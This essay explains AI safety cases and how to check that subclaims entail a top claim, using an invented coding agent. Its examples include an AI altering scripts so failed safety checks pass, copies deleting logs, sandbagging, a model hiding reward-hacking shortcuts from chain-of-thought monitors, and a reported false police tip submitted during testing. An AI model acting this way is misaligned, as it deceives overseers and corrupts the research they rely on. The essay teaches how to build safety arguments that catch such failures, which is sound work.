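# Checking whether subclaims jointly entail the top claim in AI safety arguments

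## Safety arguments, subclaims and where a gap can lie

A safety case is a document that argues, from evidence, why a system is safe enough for a particular use. Engineers developed safety cases for industries where failures can kill people. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date the formal start of the practice to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Other industries, including carmaking and healthcare, later adopted it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, the requirement that a safety case explicitly argue why the design and tests establish safety dates from the 1970s. The current layout, in which evidence supports claims, dates from the 1990s. Since about 2024 the idea has spread to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their published safety policies.

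A safety case requires more than good test results. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case*, a glossary entry from Defence Standard 00-56, requires a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case that a system is safe". *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes the argument as a hierarchy of claims that, if true, "collectively imply" that the system meets its safety objectives. A reviewer can confirm every claim in the hierarchy and still not know whether the claims jointly imply the conclusion.

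The developer normally writes the safety case. In the process that Buhl, Sett and colleagues set out, an independent third party then reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator makes the decision. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?*, a post by Buhl, Hilton and colleagues for the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes much the same roles: a writer, a red team that tries to break the argument, and a decision-maker. The red team or the decision-maker can send the document back. The post also concedes that nobody yet knows how to write a full and correct safety case for a frontier model.

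Some developers have tried parts of this process. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) assessed the risk of harmful autonomous action by their own company's models. Anthropic published the report with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent evaluator. Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months reviewing a safety case that Google DeepMind had published, with little contact with the company. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) explain that outsiders are needed because a developer judging its own system has a stake in the answer and tends to look for confirming evidence. Outsiders may also have ties to developers. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) reported doubts about the independence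 of the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI increasingly use.

### Claims, steps and evidence

A safety case is a tree of claims, which are statements that can be true or false. The top claim is the one the whole document is meant to establish. The subclaims below it are narrower and easier to check, and may have subclaims of their own. A step is the inference from a set of subclaims to the claim directly above them. The evidence is at the bottom of the tree and consists of records of what somebody observed or did, such as test results, logs and expert reviews.

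Rushby (2017), in *Assurance and Assurance Cases*, says that people must judge whether the evidence for a lowest-level claim is strong enough for them to accept it, whereas the support that claims give to higher claims is a matter of logic. Writers sometimes skip the steps between claims. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published AI case for placing evidence directly under the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack, with no argument in between.

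A small example will serve to make the rest concrete. Model M is a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code with little supervision. A company wants to use it in research on AI safety, and its staff write the following:

- Top claim C: Model M, used as a coding agent inside one company for six months, will not sabotage its safety research.
- Subclaim A: No sabotage appeared in testing.
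- Subclaim B: M behaves in use as it did in testing.

M is invented, but the example is close to published work. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a tree about whether a coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5 could deliberately sabotage the code of a firm named Robot-Corp. In the example here, staff give M 2,000 research tasks in a sealed-off copy of the company's systems and read the records afterwards. For now, "sabotage" means anything M does that corrupts the research, whether or not M intends it.

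The split looks complete. Nothing bad happened in testing and use resembles testing, so nothing bad will happen in use.

### Two situations that defeat the split

Suppose that during testing M altered a script so that a few failed safety checks counted as passes, and the staff who read the records missed it. No sabotage appeared, in the ordinary sense that nobody saw any, so A is true. The company then deploys M, which alters scripts in the same way, so B is also true. But C is false, and B makes matters worse, because the more closely M repeats its behavior in testing, the more certain the sabotage becomes.

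Misconduct in testing can go unnoticed for weeks. On July 18, 2026, during a test on real websites, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 used a Philadelphia police tip form to submit an invented eyewitness account of an unsolved homicide. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on September 28. For ten weeks, staff could honestly have said that no false police tip had appeared in testing. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the real-world effect of this and similar cases as minimal. A false tip is not sabotage of research, but the two are alike in that staff may not notice either until well after it happens.

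Reading the records more carefully would close that gap, but not the next one. Suppose staff tested M one copy at a time, and the company then runs forty copies at once. One copy shortens a results table by leaving out the runs that ended in an error, which is harmless because the full logs still list them. Another copy, told to free disc space, deletes old logs, which is harmless because the results table still holds what matters. M did both things in testing, on separate occasions, and the staff rightly saw no damage. In use, two copies do these things to the same experiment, so the runs that ended in an error are missing from both the table and the logs. Those happen to be the runs in which the system under study misbehaved. Again A and B are true and C is false, and no test of a single copy, however careful, could have shown this.

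*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) supports this worry with a theorem. The paper counts an agent as safe in isolation if a system made up of that agent alone is safe on every input, and it constructs pairs of agents that are each safe in isolation but unsafe together. The agents in these pairs are different from each other, whereas M's copies differ only in their tasks and surroundings, so the theorem does not prove that M's copies will do damage. It does show that agents that are safe in isolation are not always safe together, so anyone who wants to infer that M's copies are safe together because each is safe in isolation needs a reason specific to M.

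The experimental evidence is weaker. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites studies comparing single agents with groups, and concludes that agents that behave well individually will not necessarily do so in a group. It also notes that none of the studies established that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes testing the agents together, set up as they will run in practice, over many rounds, because these failures often take time to develop.

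### The form of a step

Both situations exploit something that the staff took for granted and did not write down. A side-claim is an extra premise that states it: a reason why the subclaims suffice. With the side-claim included, every step has the same form:

(side-claim AND subclaims) implies claim

In *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask that the subclaims and the side-claim together entail the claim above them. A gap is a possible situation in which the subclaims and the side-claim are true but the claim above them is false. The situation need not be likely, and nobody has to believe it is the actual one.

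In M's case, two side-claims would cover the situations just described. The first (W1) is that staff would have noticed any sabotage that occurred in testing. The second (W2) is that copies of M working at the same time do no damage unless some copy commits sabotage by itself. No sabotage appeared in testing (A), and any sabotage would have appeared (W1), so none occurred. B, read strictly, means that M does nothing in use of a kind it did not do in testing, so no single copy commits sabotage in use. The copies therefore do no damage together either (W2), and C holds.

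Writing down W1 and W2 does not make M safer. The missed script and the vanishing error runs are as possible as before. But each of them now makes a written premise false, W1 in one case and W2 in the other, and a reviewer can ask for evidence about that premise.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) work through a similar repair in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. They consider the claim that a developer would need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take the AI system offline. Its three subclaims cover monitoring, revision of the safety case and the emergency shutdown. These subclaims imply the seven-day limit only when combined with a side-claim that the three activities follow one another without delay. Otherwise, a long weekend between two of the activities could push the total past seven days even if every subclaim were true.

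Side-claims can also matter much more than that. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), one of the eight main claims in the misalignment argument is headed "Threat modeling is sufficient". This is a side-claim about completeness, and if it is false, a harm that nobody listed can occur even if the other seven claims are true.

### Four faults that look alike

Rushby notes that officials and the press tend to blame inadequate testing after embarrassing system failures, and he thinks this confuses weak evidence with a missing subclaim. A safety case can also have two other kinds of fault.

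| Fault | In the case of M | How a reviewer could find it |
|---|---|---|
| A subclaim is false | M recognises test tasks and behaves worse in real use, so B is false | Compare conduct in use with conduct in testing |
| The evidence is weak | B may be true, but the only support for it is one afternoon of logs | Ask how much the evidence would differ if B were false |
| The top claim says the wrong thing | The company also fears that M will leak its research, and C covers only sabotage | Compare C with the decision it is meant to inform |
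| The step does not follow | Staff tested single copies and the company runs forty | Look for a situation in which A and B hold and C fails |

The top claim of a safety argument can be badly stated even when the reasoning that supports it is flawless. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues found that DeepMind's safety case did not define "severe harm", and they could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to some teams or to all of Google, which has roughly 185,000 employees. These are serious defects, but they are in how the top claim is stated, and fixing them would not correct a bad inference.

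Checking the subclaims cannot reveal a step that does not follow, so somebody has to examine the step itself. Suppose that two reviewers establish A and B beyond any doubt. They will report that A and B are true whether C is true or the forty copies are together quietly destroying the error runs, so their report does not show which is the case. More test tasks or a second reviewer for each subclaim would not help, because they would only check A and B further, and there is nothing wrong with either.

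### Valid and sound, deductive and inductive

The subclaims and side-claims of a step are its premises. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument from A and B alone to C is not valid, but adding W1 and W2 makes it valid. If M falsified results, one of the premises would be false, so the argument would still be valid but not sound.

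A deductive step has no gap because true premises guarantee the claim. The step from A, B, W1 and W2 to C is deductive. In an inductive step, the premises make the claim likely but don't guarantee it. For example, "M committed no sabotage in 2,000 test tasks" gives some support to "M will commit none in the next 2,000". But if M sabotaged one task in 10,000 at random, 2,000 test tasks would contain no sabotage about four times in five. Rushby views an inductive step as a deductive one with a missing premise, here perhaps that 2,000 tasks are enough to reveal every habit M has. Whether a safety case should therefore contain only deductive steps is disputed.

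In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, "sound" has a looser meaning. As Barrett, Fox and colleagues explain it, a safety case is sound when its deductive steps are valid and its inductive steps, including those from evidence to claim, meet a credibility threshold fixed in advance. A safety case can be sound in this sense and still contain a false premise. The definition is deliberately loose because nobody can certify that a premise about the world is true, only that the evidence for it is good.

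### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt some part of a safety case. The usual classification goes by the part under attack.

- A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim false. In week three an engineer finds that M has deleted unfavourable results, which contradicts C directly.
- An undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. The test records turn out to come from an earlier version of M.
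- An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the step. Staff tested single copies, so A and B could both be true while the copies do damage together.

One claim in the Robot-Corp tree is that a misaligned AI would need at least basic situational awareness, roughly a grasp of what it is and of its circumstances, to cause unacceptable harm. The tree also includes a rebutting defeater for that claim, which is that an AI without such awareness can still cause harm.

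Usage of these terms varies. In their 2020 paper, Bloomfield and Rushby apply "undercutting" to evidence that is inadequate for its claim, which covers some of what the list above counts as undermining. Rushby had earlier written that he did not find the classification very helpful, though he wanted every challenge and answer recorded. Eliminative argumentation goes further and supports a claim by removing such doubts one by one.

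The classification does help find gaps, because it separates doubts that more evidence could settle from doubts that it could not. If the test records come from the wrong version of M, staff can run the tests again. If the objection is that the company runs forty copies, repeating the single-copy tests will not answer it. This is a gap, so the company has to either add a premise about how the copies behave together and find evidence for it, or narrow its claim.

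## Wording the top claim and stating why the subclaims suffice

Nobody can check whether subclaims entail a top claim until the top claim has a definite meaning. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of an electrician who has just installed a light. The top claim is that the light is OK. The subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are OK, and a side-claim adds that nothing else needs considering. Somebody then objects that a light that works today may fail next week. According to a footnote in the paper, the fault is in the top claim rather than the list of parts, because the writer took "OK" to mean "OK now" without saying so. The writer can fix this by defining "OK" to mean that the light works now and should go on working for a stated time under a stated pattern of use. The word "should" may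 also need to be replaced with a probability.

### Making the claim about M precise

The claim about Model M has the same weakness. As first worded, the claim is that M will not sabotage one company's safety research while it is used there as a coding agent for six months.

"M" could mean the trained model alone, or the model together with its tools, its instructions and the notes it keeps between sessions. The difference matters because a model cannot delete a file without a tool such as a command line. If the subclaims are about the model alone and the top claim is about the whole system, the argument has a gap however strong the evidence for the subclaims is. The number of copies is also part of the system, as the vanishing error runs showed.

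The setting includes the projects M works on, its permissions and the people who may give it instructions. In *Safety case template for frontier AI*, Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) outline an argument that a model is too weak to add much to the risk of cyberattack. They want developers to specify whether a release is staged or global, and whether outsiders use the model through the developer's servers or get their own copy. A developer can't take back a model once outsiders have copies, so the argument for releasing one that way has to cover risks further in the future.

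The top claim should state whether its time period covers when M acts or when damage occurs. Suppose M writes a faulty script in June and it causes damage when a researcher first runs it in August. "No damage will occur before July" would still be true, but "nothing M does before July will cause damage" would be false. The company presumably wants the second wording. The claim should also name the version of M, since a replacement in month three would be a different model with no test record.

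The biggest problem with the first wording is that it doesn't specify severity. "Sabotage" has so far covered anything M does that corrupts the research, so a wrong label on a draft chart would count. No developer could rule that out over thousands of tasks. The company has to decide which damage would change its mind about using M, and specify that damage in the claim.

The remaining words, "will not", imply certainty. Bloomfield and Rushby allow a claim to contain a number, for example that the chance of a system failing when called upon is below 1 in 10,000. Goemans and colleagues decided against this and wrote "no unacceptable cyber risk". They argue that nobody can yet reliably assess numerical risk thresholds for frontier AI, so a number would suggest more rigour than exists. They accept that their wording leaves a lot of room for interpretation.

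A numerical limit can be useful even if nobody can measure the risk precisely, because reviewers can use it to spot arguments that fall far short. Suppose the company sets a limit of 1 in 100 for the six months, and M's copies will carry out 20,000 tasks in that time. That allows roughly one damaging task in two million. The 2,000 clean test tasks are far too few to show this, so the argument must also rest on something else. If the claim used the word "unacceptable" instead of a number, a reviewer could easily miss the shortfall.

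The staff therefore rewrite the claim:

- Top claim C: The chance is at most 1 in 100 that anything version 3 of M does between 1 January and 30 June 2027, running as up to forty copies with the tools, shared notes and permissions in the deployment plan, causes serious damage to the company's safety research. Serious damage means a wrong or missing result that the company relies on when it decides whether to release a model.

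From here on, "sabotage" is short for an action by M that causes serious damage, whether or not M intends it.

The precise claim is easier to argue for, but it doesn't quite answer the company's original question of whether M is safe enough to use. M might make many small errors that steer researchers away from a promising line of work. If none of these errors reaches a release decision, C is true even though the research is worse off. Someone has to compare the definition with the decision it serves, and the argument can have a gap at that step too.

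### The five blocks of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "concretion" for this move from a precise claim to a vaguer one. It is one of the five kinds of step, or blocks, that Assurance 2.0 allows. In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argue that writers who can use any kind of step face a "bewilderment of choice", and that a small, fixed set makes it clearer what each step has to achieve.

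| Block | What supports the claim | Example for M |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | A more precise version of the claim | "The chance of serious damage is at most 1 in 100" supports "M is safe enough to use here" |
| Substitution | A claim about another object or another property | "M does no damage on a copy of the servers" supports "M does no damage on the real servers" |
| Decomposition | Several claims, one for each item on a list | "M does not alter test scripts", "M does not delete results" and so on support "M does no damage" |
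| Calculation | Numbers that yield the number in the claim | "At most 0.5% in each quarter" supports "at most 1% over the half-year" |
| Evidence incorporation | An item of evidence | The records of 2,000 tasks support "Staff found no sabotage in 2,000 tasks" |

Calculations need side-claims too, even when the arithmetic is easy to check. Adding the chances of damage in the two quarters is safe, since the chance of damage in at least one quarter can never exceed their sum. Multiplying chances is riskier. Suppose the company runs two monitors, each of which misses one bad action in ten, and calculates that both will miss one in a hundred. That is right only if the monitors fail independently. If they have the same blind spot, both could miss one in ten.

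Evidence normally enters the tree in two stages. The lowest claim states only what somebody measured, and a substitution then leads to a claim the argument can use. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the measured claim is that tests covered a program's decisions to a set standard, and the useful claim is that the program contains no unreachable code. For M, the measured claim is that staff found no sabotage in 2,000 tasks, and the useful claim is that M committed none in them. The step between these two claims needs W1, the side-claim that staff would have noticed any sabotage. Merging the two claims into "testing showed no sabotage" hides the need for W1.

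### A substitution that fails

Many frontier models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read this chain of thought for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to take a shortcut. For example, a model might plan to edit a test so that broken code passes. Researchers call this reward hacking when the shortcut earns the model a better score in training. If a model's reasoning mentions fewer shortcuts than it used to, that does not by itself show that the model takes fewer.

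Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), contains a counterexample. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, a penalty for shortcuts accidentally reached the model's written reasoning. Hacking-related terms became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but features associated with hacking became 26% more common in the solutions. The share of the model's shortcuts that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

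A model can mention fewer shortcuts while taking more of them, if the share it mentions falls enough. If we take the 26% rise in telltale features as a rough measure of the rise in shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there would be 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would rise from about 11 to about 46, and mentioned ones would fall from about 89 to about 80, a much smaller drop than the 61% fall in hacking terms. Counting those terms would therefore have been a poor guide even to the shortcuts the model still mentioned.

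In a comparable run, the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, and hacking terms stayed about as frequent throughout, which gives some evidence about the cause. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the penalised run as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

The argument leaves out the side-claim that the model still mentions the same share of its shortcuts as before. If the writer had stated it, a reviewer could have asked whether training had put any pressure on the reasoning. Given the figures, a fall in mentions can't be treated as a fall in shortcuts, at least without checking the solutions themselves. The reasoning still has some value as evidence, because the model mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end of the run.

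This substitution matters to arguments that developers make now. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls monitorability a core pillar of the company's safety cases. Monitorability is roughly how well people can tell what a model is doing and whether it will cause harm. OpenAI's researchers studied how much models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control what they write. They regard both as imperfect proxies, but conclude that as models become more intelligent, they will become harder to monitor through their reasoning. Evidence that one version of M discloses its shortcuts should therefore not count as evidence about the next version.

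### Splits by part, period and hazard

A decomposition divides a claim over a list of items. Its side-claim has to establish that the list is complete and that the claim holds for the whole if it holds for every item.

If a writer splits the top claim by part, with one subclaim for each copy of M, some properties carry over from the parts to the whole. If no copy sends data outside the company, the forty copies together send none. "Loses no data" does not necessarily carry over, because copies that lose no data on their own can still lose data when they interact. Interaction between the parts is the usual gap in such a split, so the side-claim has to exclude it, as W2 does for M's copies. Before splitting by part, the writer should check whether the property carries over.

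When an argument is split by time period, problems tend to come from changes between the periods. Suppose the deployment plan lets M read the results archive from January and write to it from April. Staff show that M does no damage while it can only read, and that it does no damage when started fresh with write permission. But by April, M has three months of shared notes, including suggestions for files to delete, which were harmless while no copy of M could act on them. Once copies can write, they follow these suggestions, and the archive loses results even though both subclaims are true. The side-claim would have to state that nothing carried over from one period makes the next more dangerous.

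The limits in the subclaims must also together guarantee the limit in the top claim. If the company can tolerate ten lost results in the half-year, showing that M loses at most ten in each quarter is not enough, because that allows twenty over the half-year.

Published work on AI most often splits a claim by hazard or by pathway (a route by which harm could occur). In its pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic (2025) makes some general claims about the model and then gives a numbered list of pathways. The first is "diffuse sandbagging" on safety research, which is deliberately poor work spread over many tasks. For a split by hazard, Bloomfield and Rushby require a side-claim that analysts have identified all the hazards and that the split covers them both individually and in combination. The typical gap is a hazard that nobody listed. The side-claim can only be supported indirectly, for example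 by evidence that competent people diligently applied an accepted method of hazard analysis.

Even if the list of pathways is complete, their combined risk can exceed the limit in C. If M has ten pathways to serious damage and staff show that each has at most a 0.5% chance, the total could be as high as 5%, five times that limit.

### Side-claims in a cyber template

The template by Goemans and colleagues is an early example of a frontier AI argument with explicit side-claims. It starts from the claim that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk and works down to attack scenarios, then to test tasks that stand in for each scenario, and finally to the model's scores, with a side-claim at each of eight levels. In one scenario, the model would raise a "technical non-expert" to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure.

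| Basis for the step | Side-claim | Support offered |
|---|---|---|
| Separate risk areas, cyber among them | The list contains every major area, and the risks are acceptable in total | Outside assessments, hazard analysis |
| Conventional and novel attacks | Together they cover every cyberattack that matters | None |
| Selected attack scenarios | The selection is justified | Risk modelling or review by outside experts |
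| Test tasks and pass marks | They are adequate for the scenario | Experiments with people, expert opinion |
| Two aspects of the tests, the tasks and the pass marks | No other aspect matters | None |
| Ways of running the tests | They address the scenario | Expert opinion |
| Test scores | Evaluators drew out the model's full ability | A further argument about how they tried |
| Two causes of low scores, weak effort by evaluators and deliberate underperformance by the model | There is no other key cause | None |

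Goemans and colleagues leave three of the eight as assumptions without evidence. One is true by definition, since every attack is either conventional or novel. The other two, that only two aspects of the tests matter and that low scores have only two key causes, could be false. One of the template's own defeaters points to a possible third aspect of the tests. Because abilities interact, combining scores from several sets of tasks may not represent everything the model can do in practice, even if the tasks are well chosen and each has a sensible pass mark.

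The template has developers test at least the easiest scenarios, those that need the least sophisticated abilities, on the grounds that a model that fails there is unlikely to be dangerous elsewhere. This requires a further premise, that the order of difficulty is roughly the same for the model as for people. If a model failed at a basic attack but could help with an advanced one, the conclusion would be false even though the test results were correct.

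Even so, the written side-claims let a reader identify and criticize the weak assumption, and a developer who uses the template can replace it with evidence. Goemans and colleagues suggest that uncertainty about completeness is perhaps the core challenge for frontier AI safety cases, because the models are opaque and can do so many things.

### The "everything else" branch

A writer can make any list exhaustive by adding a catch-all category, as in the division into conventional and novel attacks. The staff at M's company could use three subclaims: M does no damage by altering scripts, none by deleting results, and none in any other way. No hazard can fall outside that list, so the side-claim is true by logic, and a reviewer who checks only for completeness will pass it.

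The difficulty has moved into the last branch. Staff can test whether M alters scripts because they know what to look for, but nobody can design a test for "any other way". Goemans and colleagues acknowledge this, and support their branch for novel attacks with evidence that the developer will monitor for new threats, revise the safety case when one appears, and take the model offline quickly if necessary. They also caution that harm could spread faster than the monitors can notice and respond, and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

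Those measures help to show that the developer would limit the harm from a novel attack, which is weaker than the branch's claim that such attacks pose no unacceptable risk. The weaker claim implies the branch's claim only if the harm before detection is small, and for some attacks it would not be.

Definitions can leave another gap. The template defines "novel" attacks as those unlike known attacks. If the developer leaves a familiar kind of attack off its list of scenarios, evidence about novel attacks may not address it, because it isn't novel. It counts as a conventional attack, but no test covers it. "Everything else" includes such attacks only if it means everything not on the list.

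Bloomfield and Rushby have a comparable device. A writer who suspects that a split is incomplete adds a subclaim labelled "possibly missing", and the safety case stays unfinished until the writer removes it or replaces it with the subclaim that was missing. An "everything else" branch can stay in a finished safety case, and this is fine if readers judge it by the evidence beneath it. They should expect it to be the weakest branch in the tree.

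### "And", "or" and conditions for harm

In all these splits the writer has to establish every subclaim, so the subclaims are joined by "and". With some systems "or" seems more natural. Bloomfield and colleagues consider one with two redundant subsystems, either of which is enough to keep it safe. If the subclaims were "the first works" or "the second works", establishing only the first would not be enough, because nobody knows in advance which subsystem will be working. Both may be working, and then they might interfere with each other.

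The valid split covers three cases: both subsystems work, only the first works, and only the second works. Bloomfield and colleagues join these with "and", wording the subclaims as though all three cases held at once, which is impossible. It is better to read each subclaim as a conditional, such as "the system is safe when only the first subsystem works". The writer then has to establish all three conditionals. A side-claim must also exclude the remaining case, in which neither subsystem works.

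Writers sometimes offer two separate arguments for the same claim in case reviewers reject one. Joining them with "or" would also be a mistake, because completing either argument would then settle the claim and make the other unnecessary.

Bloomfield and colleagues find "or" appropriate in two situations. The first is a template that covers several designs. For example, a template might say that a bulb will last long enough if it is an LED or if its label guarantees 10,000 hours, and the writer develops only the branch that applies to a given building. The second is an argument that something is false or unsafe, where one failure may be enough. They warn against making such an argument by simply negating each part of a positive one. "If the bulb, switch and wiring are OK, the light is OK" does not imply that a fault in one of them makes the light fail, because the light may not need all three.

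Splitting a claim by the conditions needed for harm also uses "or". Suppose M can commit sabotage only if it has a motive, the means and an opportunity. Then C is secure if M lacks a motive, lacks the means or lacks an opportunity, and the writer needs to establish only one of these. Anthropic's pilot report makes two general claims of this type, that the model has weak deception capabilities on complex tasks (means) and that it lacks consistent dangerous goals (motive). Google DeepMind's *Evaluating frontier models for stealth and situational awareness* treats stealth and situational awareness as prerequisites for scheming, so showing that a model lacks either would be enough to rule scheming out.

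The side-claim for such a split is that harm requires each condition the writer relies on, and the typical gap is a condthat harm does not require. Motive is a clear example in M's case. C covers damage whether or not M intends it, so proof that M never wants to harm the research would not rule out a copy of M deleting logs in good faith to free disc space. The company could narrow C to intentional damage, but C would then no longer cover accidental losses like this one.

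The argument also depends on whether the same condition is absent throughout. Until April, M cannot write to the archive, so it has no opportunity to delete anything there. From April it has the opportunity, and the company relies instead on M being unable to get a deletion past the monitors. Showing that M had no opportunity from January to March does not support the top claim for later months. The writer has to establish a subclaim for each period, joined by "and", along with the side-claim about what M carries over from one period to the next.

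## How strict a step must be and what logic can check

Side-claims have closed the gaps in the argument about Model M, but each one is another premise to support. A writer could avoid this work by using inductive steps, but safety engineers disagree about whether inductive steps are good enough.

Rushby (2016) gives the usual reasoning for allowing inductive steps in a safety case. People's knowledge of the world and of the system is incomplete, and their tools and reasoning may be flawed, so a safety case cannot be expected to prove its top claim. The argument as a whole is therefore inductive, and engineers traditionally took this to mean that every step in it could be inductive too.

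### The case for deductive steps

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) agree that the top claim is never certain, but they still want steps to be "as deductive as possible and inductive only as strictly necessary". They reconcile the two by putting all the uncertainty in the premises. Because the premises of a safety case are only "reasonable or plausible", so is the conclusion, but the steps between them add no further uncertainty.

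Suppose that A and B strongly suggest C but do not entail it. Then the step has a gap. Call the premise that would close it X. With X included, the step is deductive:

(side-claim AND X AND subclaims) implies claim

The writer of an inductive step relies on a premise, X, without knowing what it is. W2, the side-claim about copies of M working together, was such a premise until someone thought about running forty copies. Nobody had written it down, so nobody looked for evidence. An unwritten premise is more dangerous than a written one with weak support, because a reviewer can see that the written one is weak. Bloomfield and Rushby say that every inductive step contains an "anonymous doubt", which they would rather eliminate or name.

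Bloomfield and Rushby's wording has become stricter over time. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they write that if subclaims merely "strongly suggest" the claim above them, either the step is fallacious or subclaims are missing. They still accept inductive steps in an unfinished safety case, and they tolerate some in a finished one if the writer has recorded the gap. In one of their examples, a system is designed to withstand two faults but three are possible, so a step that considers only two or fewer is not deductive. The writer could add an assumption that a third fault will not occur, but Bloomfield and Rushby prefer to attach a defeater to the step because that acknowledges the concern more openly.

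### The case against

Bloomfield and Rushby call their approach "natural language deductivism". The philosopher Trudy Govier introduced the term as a criticism, arguing that informal arguments are not really deductive. People often argue by analogy, for instance. *The Problem of Missing Premises*, a chapter on the theory of argument, describes a disagreement about such arguments. Some theorists insist that every analogy has a missing premise that would make it deductive, while others treat analogies as a distinct type of argument that needs no such premise.

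The critics have a point. Suppose the writer argues that M will probably do no damage because it resembles an earlier model, L, in its training and tools, and the company used L for a year without damage. To make this argument deductive, the writer could add the premise that any model resembling L in training and tools does no damage. That premise is probably false, and it goes well beyond what the writer originally meant. The original analogy gave its conclusion modest support, but the deductive version, though valid, relies on a premise that no reviewer should accept.

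Rushby, in *The Indefeasibility Criterion For Effective Assurance Cases*, replies that he wants a suitable standard of justification for safety cases, not a description of informal arguments. This answers the charge that deductivism misdescribes how people argue, but it doesn't justify the sweeping premise about L. A better solution is to move the analogy to the bottom of the tree, where L's clean year can be evidence for a premise such as W2. Assurance 2.0 already lets people weigh evidence without requiring it to entail anything.

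Another alternative is the model of argument that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin proposed in the 1950s. A Toulmin-style argument includes its hedges, as in "No sabotage appeared in testing, and models usually behave in use as they did in testing, so presumably M will commit no sabotage, unless it can tell tests from real use." The "unless" clause stays open for discussion, and what counts as a good enough reason depends on the field.

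In *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, Rushby (2015) thinks it unfortunate that Toulmin influenced some pioneers of safety cases. In a deductive argument, anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion, whatever the subject. Toulmin was concerned with fields such as ethics and aesthetics, where people may not agree on premises, and gave up this separation of reasoning from subject matter. A reviewer could accept everything in the Toulmin-style argument about M and still not know how far to rely on a conclusion qualified by "presumably".

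Frontier AI is arguably closer to Toulmin's contested fields than aircraft software is, since experts disagree about basic questions such as whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. But their disagreement is a good reason to write the disputed premise down. If the word "presumably" stands in for it, two reviewers can disagree about the conclusion without discovering why.

A third option is to keep steps inductive and measure how strong they are. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) assigns each step two judgements: how credible the conclusion is if the premise is true, and how credible it is if the premise is false. A deductive step is the special case in which a true premise makes the conclusion certain. These judgements are more informative than the label "inductive", but they don't identify what would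 break the step, so a reviewer who reads that A and B make C 95% credible still wouldn't know about the vanishing error runs.

### Does a side-claim only rename the gap?

Adding the side-claim "if A and B are true, then C is true" makes any step from A and B to C deductive, but it gives no new reason to believe C. Critics can make the same objection to a completeness side-claim such as "we have listed every hazard", which seems only to restate the gap it was meant to close.

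Rushby replies that hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm, provides evidence for the side-claim. The evidence covers the method engineers used, how diligently they applied it, how well it has worked in the past and which standards they followed. A potential gap has become a premise with evidence that people can weigh, and Rushby denies that this is a trick.

Whether he is right depends on the side-claim. W1 is the claim that staff would have noticed any sabotage in testing. They can check this by planting 100 acts of sabotage in copies of the test records and counting how many the readers find. If the readers find only 60, that is strong evidence against W1, however well M behaves. The only way to check "if A and B are true, then C is true" is to wait and see whether M does damage. W1 is therefore a real improvement on the gap it replaced.

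A completeness side-claim is in between, because the evidence for it is only indirect. Bloomfield and Rushby concede that nobody can know that all hazards have been identified. They say a split by hazard amounts to saying "we know of no circumstances where it is unsafe", which is weaker than saying that the system is safe in all circumstances.

The reply is also weaker for AI than for aircraft. Reviewers can examine the record of an established method of hazard analysis, but no method has much of a record of finding the hazards of frontier models. Feakins and colleagues point out that standards are lacking too. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves warn that it may be infeasible to find reasons for believing claims about a machine-learning system after the fact, because nobody designed its inner structure to provide them.

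Writing down a side-claim may not reduce doubt. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) say in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the conditions recorded in side-claims are often the main source of the remaining doubt. A reviewer with limited time should probably start with those conditions.

### Three conditions for a good split

Requirements engineers, who work out what a system must do before anyone builds it, face a similar problem when they divide a goal into subgoals. In 1996 Robert Darimont and Axel van Lamsweerde published formal conditions for doing this correctly. Applied to claims, the main ones are:

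- Entailment: the subclaims, together with assumptions about the domain, imply the claim.
- No redundancy: without any one of the subclaims, the rest would not imply it.
- Consistency: the subclaims and assumptions can all be true together.

The domain assumptions serve as side-claims. Entailment rules out a gap between the premises and the top claim, but inconsistent premises entail any claim, so the subclaims and assumptions must also be consistent with each other.

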